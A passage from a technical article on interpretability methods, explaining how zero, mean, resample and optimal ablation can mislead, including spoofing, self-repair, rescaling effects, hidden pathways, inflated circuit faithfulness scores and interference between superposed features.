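| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Counterfactual mean ablation uses the component's average output over the edited sentences.

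For the median component, the gap is nine times the optimal gap under zero ablation, almost six times under resample ablation and three times under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of such a component's measured importance under zero ablation, 82% under resample ablation and 67% under mean ablation. These are minimum figures, because the optimal gap may also include some spoofing.

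The ratios describe the median component, which probably contributes little to IOI, since Wang and colleagues traced the task to only 26 heads. When ablating a component removes little information, spoofing can easily account for most of the measured effect. Spoofing's share may be smaller for the heads that contribute most to the task.

The results also depend on what counts as deletion. Suppose a head's only role in IOI is to signal that the next word is a name. It sends the same signal on every IOI sentence, so the optimal constant can supply it, and the head's gap is zero even though the model still needs that signal.

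The choice of method matters even more when researchers ablate many components together. They often do this to test a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to be enough for a task, by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for good IOI circuits with 1,000 connections between components. The gap between the circuit and the full model was 32% smaller with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than with mean ablation, and 88% smaller than with resample ablation.

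The ablation method also affects how well the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand compares with alternatives. Under optimal ablation, it looks nearly as good as possible, since the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller. It looks poor under the other methods, where the search found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% smaller.

### Is any replacement natural?

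Some researchers prefer resampling because the component actually produces the replacement value on some input. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used resampling to study factual recall in a seven-billion-parameter language model, and called it "probably the most principled" of the methods they compared. A resampled value is more likely to keep the usual properties of the network's activations, such as the very large values that a few dimensions often have. *MIB* gives a similar reason for using counterfactual values in its benchmark.

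McGrath and colleagues note that zero is usually off-distribution unless the network was trained with some of its layers missing. Training with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, could make zero a neutral value, but Li and Janson point out that this would change the model under study. It would also encourage the model to spread the same computation over many components, making each harder to interpret.

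Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention inside a network, including resampling, is off-distribution because activations nearly determine one another. For example, a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Changing one activation and leaving the rest alone therefore creates a combination that would almost never occur naturally, even if the new value is common on its own.

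These two positions are compatible because the case for resampling is about the component's own output, while Li and Janson's argument is about the activations as a whole. In the yes/no example, the component often outputs (5, −1), but never when the rest of the network carries the signal for "yes".

Whether a replacement is off-distribution is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Later layers may respond to an unusual value as they would to the original, so it does no damage. Resampling can cause spoofing even when the resulting state is natural. If the component were the only source of the yes/no signal, resampling would sometimes give later layers exactly the activations from the opposite case, and the model would confidently give the wrong answer.

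Resampling also gives noisy results. For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues used replacement values from 15 other prompts. On average, these reduced the ablated layer's direct contribution to the predicted word to about zero, but the effects of individual replacements varied widely. In the yes/no example, each draw gives a loss of either 0.018 or 0.693 nats, so the average of 15 draws has a standard error of about 0.09 nats, a quarter of the expected loss of 0.356.

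### When the methods disagree

Zero and mean ablation of the same component can change a measurement in opposite directions. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, an independent researcher looked for the attention heads that drive one feature in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The feature was a direction in activation space that seemed to respond to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zero-ablating head L12H3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, while mean-ablating it increased the activation by 7%.

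A constant in the head's output, like the 5 in the yes/no example, would explain most of this difference, because zero ablation removes the constant and mean ablation keeps it. Mean ablation may still be the wrong method here, because the researcher took the average over the test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head strengthened the feature by the same amount on every sequence, mean ablation would leave that contribution in place, and the experiment would not detect it.

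At most, this experiment shows that the sign of an effect can reverse. It covers one feature in one layer of one model, the effect sizes come from a single run, and the researcher did not try resampling. It also measured the strength of a feature rather than the model's performance.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared how the methods affect model performance. They ablated attention neurons, the individual numbers in a head's output before its last matrix, in three language models and an image classifier called ViT. They also introduced peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. They selected half of the neurons at random and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

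| Model | Log loss, intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample (best of the versions tried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
| ViT | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, though its advantage over mean ablation was often no larger than the variation between seeds. Most attention neurons have symmetric distributions centred on zero, so their peak and mean are both close to zero. The choice of replacement value matters more for the minority with unusual distributions. Some have two peaks, like the signal in the yes/no example. Replacing that signal with one of its peaks, such as (5, 1), is right half the time and contradictory the other half. In the linear version, this gives the same loss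 as resampling, 0.356.

The poor results for resampling should be read with care, because Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text (random pixels for ViT) instead of other examples of the same task. Even so, resampling was not always worst. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, replacements from random tokens gave a loss of 11.32, compared with 12.99 for zero, 13.31 for the mean and 13.53 for the peak. This does not contradict the proof about optimal ablation, because the optimal constant may be different from all three of those.

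The most reassuring evidence comes from Li and Subramani (2026), who tested in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* whether their findings held under both zero and mean ablation. They studied six tasks in five models with about two to four billion parameters. For each task, they found one circuit of attention heads and MLPs and another of individual MLP neurons, then ablated each circuit and measured the drop in accuracy on all six tasks.

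The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs. For neuron circuits, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers chose the neurons. Their main conclusion also held under both methods. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29 points more than removing another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 36 points more under mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the difference was only one or two points under either method. These figures are for one of the researchers' two ways of finding circuits, and the other gave the same overall pattern.

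This is good evidence about large effects, but ablation gains are often only a few points. In Llama-3.2-3B, zero-ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs did 0.6 points less damage than zero-ablating another task's circuit, but with mean ablation it did 2.9 points more. The correlation may also be high partly because some ablations leave the model with almost no accuracy under both methods. Li and Subramani did not test resample or optimal ablation, or the removal of single heads.

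### The dataset decides what the mean removes

Mean ablation removes the variation in a component's output across a dataset and keeps whatever is constant. The same component can therefore seem important or unimportant depending on which dataset the researcher averaged over.

Suppose yes/no questions make up 10% of a larger collection of text, and the component in the yes/no example outputs 5 as its first number on those questions and 1 on all other text. Its second number averages zero on both. The component's mean output is then (5, 0) over the questions but (1.4, 0) over the whole collection. In the linear version of the example, replacing the component's output with one mean or the other gives very different results on the same questions.

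| Dataset for the mean | Replacement | Average log loss (nats) | Increase over the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | (5, 0) | 0.127 | 0.109 |
| The whole collection | (1.4, 0) | 0.894 | 0.876 |

The component looks eight times as important by the second measure. Replacing its output with the average over the questions removes only the signal that separates "yes" from "no", while using the average over the whole collection also removes most of the signal that the input is a yes/no question. The right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

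An unbalanced dataset can also bias the replacement towards the more common answer, even if the component is neutral on average over a balanced dataset. If "yes" were right on 80% of the questions, the mean would be (5, 0.6), which adds 1.2 to the logit difference in favour of "yes" on every question.

Resampling depends on the dataset in the same way. McGrath and colleagues count this as an advantage, because choosing the dataset lets a researcher hold some properties of the input fixed while others vary. *MIB* says that in counterfactual ablation, the choice of edited input largely defines the task. If the edit replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random name, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, not whether it produces the right name.

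Researchers also have to decide whether to take one average for the whole text or a separate average for each position. Li and Janson averaged activations over 20,000 IOI sentences separately at each position, which preserves what is typical of that position. But the sentences differ in length, so only the longest reach the last positions. If only one sentence reaches a position, the average there is that sentence's own activation, and ablating the component on that sentence changes nothing at that position. To avoid this, they used a single average for all positions from the end of the shortest sentence onwards.

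## How can an off-distribution activation raise a score?

Ablation usually makes a network worse, because later layers have learned to work with the activations that occur on ordinary inputs. But sometimes an unfamiliar replacement value raises a score. It may do so by removing variation that was irrelevant to the task. It may also make the model more confident by shrinking the vector that the final layer rescales, cause later layers to overcorrect, or activate part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. The last three effects can occur even when the component was helping with the task.

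### Averaging out irrelevant variation

Mean ablation can improve log loss just by holding a component steady. Suppose a component adds a list of numbers n to the logits, the rest of the network supplies the logits z, and y is the correct answer. The log loss is

ℓ(z + n, y) = ln(sum over tokens i of exp(z_i + n_i)) − (z_y + n_y).

As noted earlier, log loss is a convex function of the logits. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average. If n has mean μ and varies independently of both z and y, then for any given z and y,

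average over n of ℓ(z + n, y) ≥ ℓ(z + μ, y).

After averaging both sides over z and y, the left side is the intact model's expected loss and the right side is the mean-ablated model's. Mean ablation therefore cannot raise the expected loss. It lowers the loss unless n varies only by adding the same amount to every logit, which does not change the probabilities.

For example, suppose there are two possible answers, and the rest of the network puts the right one ahead by 1. The component adds 3 to this margin half the time and subtracts 3 the other half.

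| Method | Right answer's logit minus the wrong one's | Average log loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 4 or −2 | 1.073 | 50% |
| Mean | 1 | 0.313 | 100% |
| Resample | 4 or −2 | 1.073 | 50% |

Resampling replaces one irrelevant value with another from the same distribution. The new value is also independent of z and y, so the expected loss stays the same.

The inequality applies to log loss but not to accuracy. If the rest of the network had put the wrong answer ahead by 1, the component would have corrected half of the answers by chance. Mean ablation would then lower accuracy from 50% to 0%, even though log loss would still fall from 2.073 to 1.313 nats.

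When there are two answers and the margin varies only a little, the gain from mean ablation is about p(1 − p)/2 times the variance of the margin, where p is the probability of the right answer. If p is 0.8 and the margin's standard deviation is 0.5, the gain is about 0.02 nats.

The derivation assumes that the component adds directly to the logits, with no later layer or rescaling in between. It also assumes that the component's variation is unrelated to what the rest of the network does, which may well be false. Suppose a second component, working in parallel, always adds −n. The intact model's margin is then always 1, and its loss is 0.313 nats. Mean-ablating the first component leaves nothing to cancel the second one's variation, so the loss rises to 1.073 nats.

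A component that met these conditions on all of the training text would do net harm, which training should already have reduced. The conditions are more likely to hold on a narrow task. For example, a component that tracks whether a text is formal or informal may help predict many words, but on arithmetic questions it may only shift the logits at random. Removing this variation would then improve the arithmetic score but make predictions on other text worse.

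*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists several known objections to mean ablation, including that it can have "unpredictable effects on measured performance". Under the conditions above, we can at least predict that the effect will raise the ablated model's score.

### Dividing by a smaller number

Most language models rescale the final vector before computing the logits. Two common methods are RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. With either method, the logits depend on how large the answer's part of the vector is relative to the whole.

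Suppose the final vector has 3 units along the direction that favours the model's chosen answer, and 4 units at right angles to it that contribute nothing directly to any logit. The vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by the length leaves 3/5 = 0.6 along the answer direction. If an ablation removes the 4 units, the length falls to 3 and the same division leaves 3/3 = 1.0. Every logit grows by two thirds in magnitude, even though the removed units contributed nothing directly to any of them.

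An ablation that changes only the model's confidence leaves accuracy the same, but its effect on log loss depends on how confident the model was beforehand. Suppose that on a two-choice test, the logit of the model's chosen answer is 1.8 higher than the other answer's before the ablation and 3.0 higher after it, which raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.86 to 0.95.

| How often the model's choice is right | Log loss before (nats) | Log loss after (nats) |
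|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.243 | 0.199 |
| 86% | 0.405 | 0.469 |
| 80% | 0.513 | 0.649 |

The loss falls only in the first row, where the model was underconfident. Slight underconfidence is not enough, because the ablation can raise the model's confidence too far. In this example, the extra confidence lowers the loss only if the model's choice is right more than about 91% of the time.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived a formula for this effect when a head's output goes straight to the final rescaling. The head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's logit, measured on the original scale. If S is the number that the model divides by before the ablation and S′ the number after it, then

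change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the correct answer's original logit is 10 and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, a smaller drop than 0.5. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.1 changes it by 0.2 − 0.102 = +0.098, so the logit rises even though the head supported the correct answer.

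Rushing and Nanda measured how the divisor changed when they ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Their explanation is that when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably predicting it too. The head's output then points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter.

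For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even where the head's direct effect was positive. In this model, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer work in parallel, so no other component reads the output of a head in the last layer, and only the rescaling can explain the rise. Zero ablation does not always have such a strong effect. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three methods changed the scale by similar amounts.

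### Later layers that overcorrect

Later components can partly make up for an ablated one, through the self-repair described earlier. Rushing and Nanda measure it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If self-repair were 0.7, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.2, so the head would appear harmful.

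Wang and colleagues first saw such compensation in the IOI task. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name, backup heads took over. McGrath and colleagues later found it across whole layers in their study of factual recall. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its support for the model's chosen answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower that answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

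This compensation was incomplete on average, but Rushing and Nanda found that it varied greatly from token to token. They resample-ablated individual heads in several models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on general text. For many late heads, self-repair made up for only part of the loss on average, so removing the head still slightly lowered the correct token's logit. On some tokens, self-repair was much larger than the head's direct effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

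One way for this to happen involves what McGrath and colleagues call erasure.

1. A head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit.
2. A later MLP responds to the head's output by subtracting 1.2 from the same logit.
3. Together they lower the logit by 0.2.
4. When a researcher ablates the head, the MLP no longer has anything to erase, and the logit rises by 0.2.

The measured gain is real on this token, because the head and the later component together lowered the right answer's logit. But it would be wrong to conclude that the head was writing against the right answer. Erasure produces a gain only if the later component removes more than the head wrote. In Rushing and Nanda's example, it erases only 70% of the head's contribution, so ablating the head still lowers the logit, by 0.3 instead of 1.0.

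They traced much of this response to a few neurons in each case. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined in Llama-7B, the most important of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved also varied with the text, so a gain on one set of prompts may not carry over to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

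The rescaling step also contributes to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they describe this as a rough guide. They used only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and capped each token's share between 0% and 100%. With the cap, shares of −50%, 20% and 400% would average 40% instead of 123%. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and self-repair restores 0.6, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.3 and 30% of the self-repair is 0.18.

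### Why networks repair themselves

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a network in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout causes a network to develop backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that still work without it.

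Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may act as a draft of the final prediction, with each layer correcting the errors that remain. A later head that can do the same job as an early one would then normally have nothing to correct, but if the early head is removed, the error remains and the later head corrects it. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, they note that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token.

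*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the intact model, rather than from a response to damage. On this account, ablating one side weakens the opposition from the other. Of the heads it tested on IOI, all seven that followed its proposed rule opposed other components in this way. An ablation gain would then show that the opposition already existed, but not whether it is useful on other text.

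*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found signs of both backup and opposition. It removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier information. The backup response grew, while the copy suppression described earlier weakened almost to nothing. Hiding the removed heads' direct contribution from only the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the backup heads must also react to indirect changes elsewhere in the network.

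Further training can also change the strength of the repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) trained a model further on IOI and found that self-repair of one name-copying head grew steadily at first. The same ablation could therefore give different results before and after further training, even if the head's role stayed the same.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs leave silent

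A replacement value can also raise a score by switching on a part of the network that has no role in the intact model's answer. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such a part a hidden pathway. They show that several common ways of editing activations create values the network does not normally produce, and divide the results into harmless and pernicious cases.

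A change is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer's output is the same however unusual h + v is. A pernicious change activates a hidden pathway and can make the network give the expected answer for a reason that never applies on ordinary inputs.

The smallest example is a network that takes four numbers as input and adds up the outputs of three units. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

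unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two ordinary inputs, and unit 3 is inactive on all four. Grant and colleagues added the average difference between the classes to the "B" inputs, a common way to test what a direction represents. Both answers changed to "A", as intended. But on one of the two inputs, the change came entirely from unit 3, which the network never uses to recognise "A".

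Zero ablation can activate the same hidden pathway. h₃ is 1 on every ordinary input, so it carries no information about the class. These are the totals before and after setting h₃ to zero.

| Input (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Class | Total, intact | Total with h₃ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0 |

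The gap between the classes has grown by 1. If a later layer needed a total of at least 0.3 to answer "A", the ablation would also correct the answer for the first input. The gain comes from unit 3, which had been inactive because h₃ was always 1, and not from removing wrong information, since h₃ held none. Mean ablation would have no effect here because the mean of h₃ is also 1.

Averaging whole inputs can also make this network give a wrong answer, as the mean did in the last section's yes/no example. The average of the two "A" inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units output zero on this input, so the network's answer is "B".

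Grant and colleagues also warn about dormant changes, which appear only in some contexts. They extended the example with a third class, "C", and a number that describes the context. With one edited input, the network answered "A" as intended when this number was below 0.75 but switched to "C" above it. Without the edit, the number would have had to reach 1 to produce "C". A test that used only values below 0.75 would have found nothing wrong. They acknowledge having no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

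### Trying to detect hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four existing language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway became active only when a signal exceeded the highest value it had reached on the test prompts, so the models' behaviour on those prompts did not change. The researchers could then switch the pathways off to see which edits depended on them.

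The experiments used two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a person. Most of the edits replaced or shifted an activation to make the model give the opposite answer. An edit succeeded through the wrong mechanism if the model gave the intended answer only when the hidden pathways were on.

Liu and Chen compared two ways to detect these cases. The first measured how far the edited activation was from ordinary ones. The second was a causal test, which reran the model with each later neuron kept within its normal range for when the model gives that answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. A third method first moved the later activations towards nearby natural patterns and then applied the same limits.

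Each score below is the probability that a method rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover the models and tasks.

| Method | Pathway pushes neurons outside their usual range | Only the combination of neurons is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each later neuron to its usual range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
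| Moving towards natural patterns, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from ordinary activations was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from those that used a hidden pathway, because the hidden-pathway successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the normal route often requires a larger one. So a replacement value that looks natural may still succeed through a hidden pathway.

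The causal test works well when individual neurons behave unusually, but Liu and Chen point out that it was designed to detect this. Pathways are harder to detect when every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is new. None of the methods detected such pathways reliably, especially on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Searching for an edit makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations between two inputs also swaps the model's answers. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways could push neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successes relied mostly on those pathways. Optimal ablation also searches by gradient descent, so it carries a similar risk, as Li and Janson acknowledge. The risk is probably lower because optimal ablation must find a single constant for all inputs, but Liu and Chen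 did not test this.

Planted pathways can be used to test what a detector can find, but they don't measure how common such pathways are in real models. When Liu and Chen applied the range test to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard edits depended heavily on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, when they forced the search to avoid both the direction it would normally have found and the main directions in which activations vary. About 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task then looked suspicious, but without planted pathways they could not confirm the cause.

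These checks are good at detecting only one kind of hidden pathway. In the modified models, the same test caught 80–94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when neurons left their usual range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The experiments also tested whether edits could change an answer, not whether ablation could improve performance. They show that a successful result can come from the wrong mechanism, but not how many published ablation gains arise that way.

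### Circuits that outperform the whole model

Ablation can disturb a network most when researchers test a circuit, because they replace everything outside it. The result is a faithfulness score, often the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100%.

A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit may have left out components that make the right answer less likely, or the replacement values may have made that answer more likely. The score alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

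Miller and colleagues retested the 26-head IOI circuit, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when whole heads outside the circuit were mean-ablated. They instead ablated individual connections between components, leaving only those that the circuit specifies, at the word positions it specifies. The median score was then well over 100%, even though they consider this test the best match to the original description of the circuit.

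Ablating connections at every word position gave a lower score. Mean ablation gave higher scores than resample ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. The averaging inequality does not explain this difference, because the logit difference is a linear function of the logits. If everything after the ablated parts were also linear, the mean and a set of resampled values with the same mean would give the same average logit difference. The gap must therefore come from nonlinear steps inside the network, such as attention and rescaling, or from differences between the samples.

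Some individual prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An ordinary circuit can score this high if the full model has almost no preference on that prompt. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

For the same reason, the order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's average gives 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%. The original IOI study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second.

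Many newer studies also subtract a baseline, the score with everything ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline),

so that a perfect circuit scores 1 and a completely ablated model scores 0. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) notes that a similar formula typically keeps scores between 0 and 1, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees it. If the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 3.5 and the baseline 0.5, faithfulness is 3.0/2.5, or 1.2. With a baseline of −1, it would be 4.5/4, or about 1.13. As long as the full model scores above the baseline, subtracting the baseline changes the size of the excess but cannot remove it.

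The baseline depends on the replacement values. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, a clear case of spoofing, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identified 189 heads that a Qwen model uses to learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. For two kinds of label, the circuit favoured the right label more strongly with the other heads ablated than the intact model did. The choice between mean and resample ablation seems to matter less in this case.

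| Heads kept | Replacement | Change in margin, symbols as labels | Change in margin, rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Resample | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| Circuit | Mean | +0.93 | +1.62 |
| Random set | | −0.64 | −0.98 |

The gain appeared under both methods, and resampling does not average out variation, so averaging is an unlikely explanation. The study's explanation is that the late heads it removed, on balance, hold back the right label. The random set's poor result also suggests that the gain depends on which heads remain. The size of the gain is less certain, because a badly chosen set of replacement prompts could move the study's results by up to a nat in either direction. Even if the late heads do hold back the right label here, they may be useful on text where the pattern in the examples does not continue.

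## How can interference between features make removal help one task and hurt another?

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but only if their directions overlap. When two features overlap, a component that writes one also slightly changes how later layers read the other. Removing the component makes the second feature easier to read but loses the first, so a task that relies on the second improves while a task that needs the first gets worse. A similar trade-off can arise without overlap, when two tasks need different responses to the same feature. Researchers have found attention heads in language models that help with some inputs and hurt with others, but they have not traced the gains from removing them to overlapping features.

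### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space. If feature i has value x_i and direction w_i, the activation vector is

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + …

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. If every direction has length 1, then

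reading of feature i = x_i + sum over the other features j of x_j (w_i · w_j).

The sum at the end is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to represent more than m features by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps can be small because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

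Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the features. When all the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31.

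For a network without a nonlinear step, the loss is roughly

sum over i of I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of I_j (W_j · W_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i and W_i is its direction, which may have any length. Representing a feature lowers the first sum, but overlap raises the second, and such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Adding a ReLU changes this because it turns negative readings into zero. A negative bias before the ReLU can also remove small positive readings, at the cost of weakening the real ones.

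Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, give an example that shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Suppose a network has one number in which to store two features, "French" and "computer code". Each is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise. The network stores

h = French − code

and reads "French" as ReLU(h) and "code" as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct for a French novel, an English-language program and an English novel. They fail only on a program with French comments, where h is zero and the network reads both features as absent.

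If each feature is independently present in 5% of texts, both are present in 0.25%. Sharing one number between them then gives an average squared error of 0.0025 for each feature, or 0.005 in total. A network that used the number only for "French" would have a total error of 0.05, because it would miss every program. Sharing gives a lower total error whenever each feature is present less than half the time.

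### Removing one of two overlapping features

Now suppose that a network represents the sentiment of a text, s, and its formality, f. Sentiment is +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and formality is +1 for formal and −1 for informal. The two are independent, all values are equally likely, and the directions have length 1 and dot product 0.5. The readings are

sentiment: s + 0.5f

formality: f + 0.5s.

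Each reading is off by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. If a researcher removes the component that writes formality, the sentiment reading becomes exactly s. The formality reading becomes 0.5s, which is off by 0.5 when the two features agree and by 1.5 when they disagree. Its average squared error is therefore (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. Zero and mean ablation give the same result because the component's average output is zero.

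| | Intact | Component that writes formality removed | Formality direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in sentiment | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Error in formality | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.0625 |

In the last column, the researcher instead removes everything in h along the formality direction. Part of the sentiment signal also lies along that direction, so the sentiment reading shrinks to 0.75s. Sentiment still improves, but less than when the component stops writing.

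A test of sentiment alone would show a large gain from either removal. Removing the component would lower a weighted average of the two errors only if sentiment had more than 80% of the weight.

This example has only two features in two dimensions, so a network could avoid the interference by reading sentiment along a direction at right angles to the formality direction, and formality along a direction at right angles to the sentiment direction. A network with more features than dimensions can't do this for every feature.

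Suppose the network also represents tense, with +1 for past and −1 for present, and arranges the three directions in a plane at angles of 120°. The dot product of each pair is now −0.5. The best linear readout multiplies each reading by two thirds, which leaves an average squared error of 0.33 per feature. Removing the tense component lowers the errors in sentiment and formality to 0.22 each but raises the error in tense to 1.22, so the total error rises from 1 to 1.67.

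With this readout, making the tense signal slightly stronger or weaker would raise the total error. The network is therefore at a stationary point of the kind described earlier, yet removing one component improves performance on two of its three tasks.

### Which test items show the gain

The gain from removing an overlapping feature depends on how often that feature affects the test items. In the example with French and computer code, removing the component that writes "code" leaves h equal to "French".

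| Average squared error | Intact | "Code" component removed |
|---|---|---|
| "French", on ordinary text | 0.0025 | 0 |
| "Code", on ordinary text | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| "French", on programs with French comments | 1 | 0 |
| "Code", on programs with French comments | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary text, the removal improves the "French" reading only very slightly and increases the total error tenfold. On programs with French comments, it corrects every "French" reading and does not make the "code" reading worse, because the intact network was already getting that wrong. A researcher would have to test programs without French comments to see the harm.

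Texts with both features are a rare subset of the kind described earlier, so a test set containing only these texts would show the largest gain.

The direction of the interference also matters if the score is a margin instead of a squared error. The overlap between sentiment and formality strengthens the sentiment reading when the two features have the same sign and weakens it when they have opposite signs. Removing formality would therefore raise the margin on informal praise and formal complaints, but lower it on formal praise and informal complaints.

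In a large network, each overlap may be small, but many can add up. Suppose 50 other features are active, each with a value of 1 and an overlap of either +0.03 or -0.03 with the feature being read. If the signs are random, the combined interference typically shifts the reading by about 0.2. If the signs are all the same, it shifts the reading by 1.5, which is more than the feature being read contributes when its own value is 1. Test items written from a single template tend to share many features, so interference may shift the reading in the same direction on all of them.

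### Two tasks that disagree about one input

The theorem by Nguyen and colleagues about conflicting tasks shows another way that ablation can improve performance. Let U, V and W be independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a, b and c be positive constants.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
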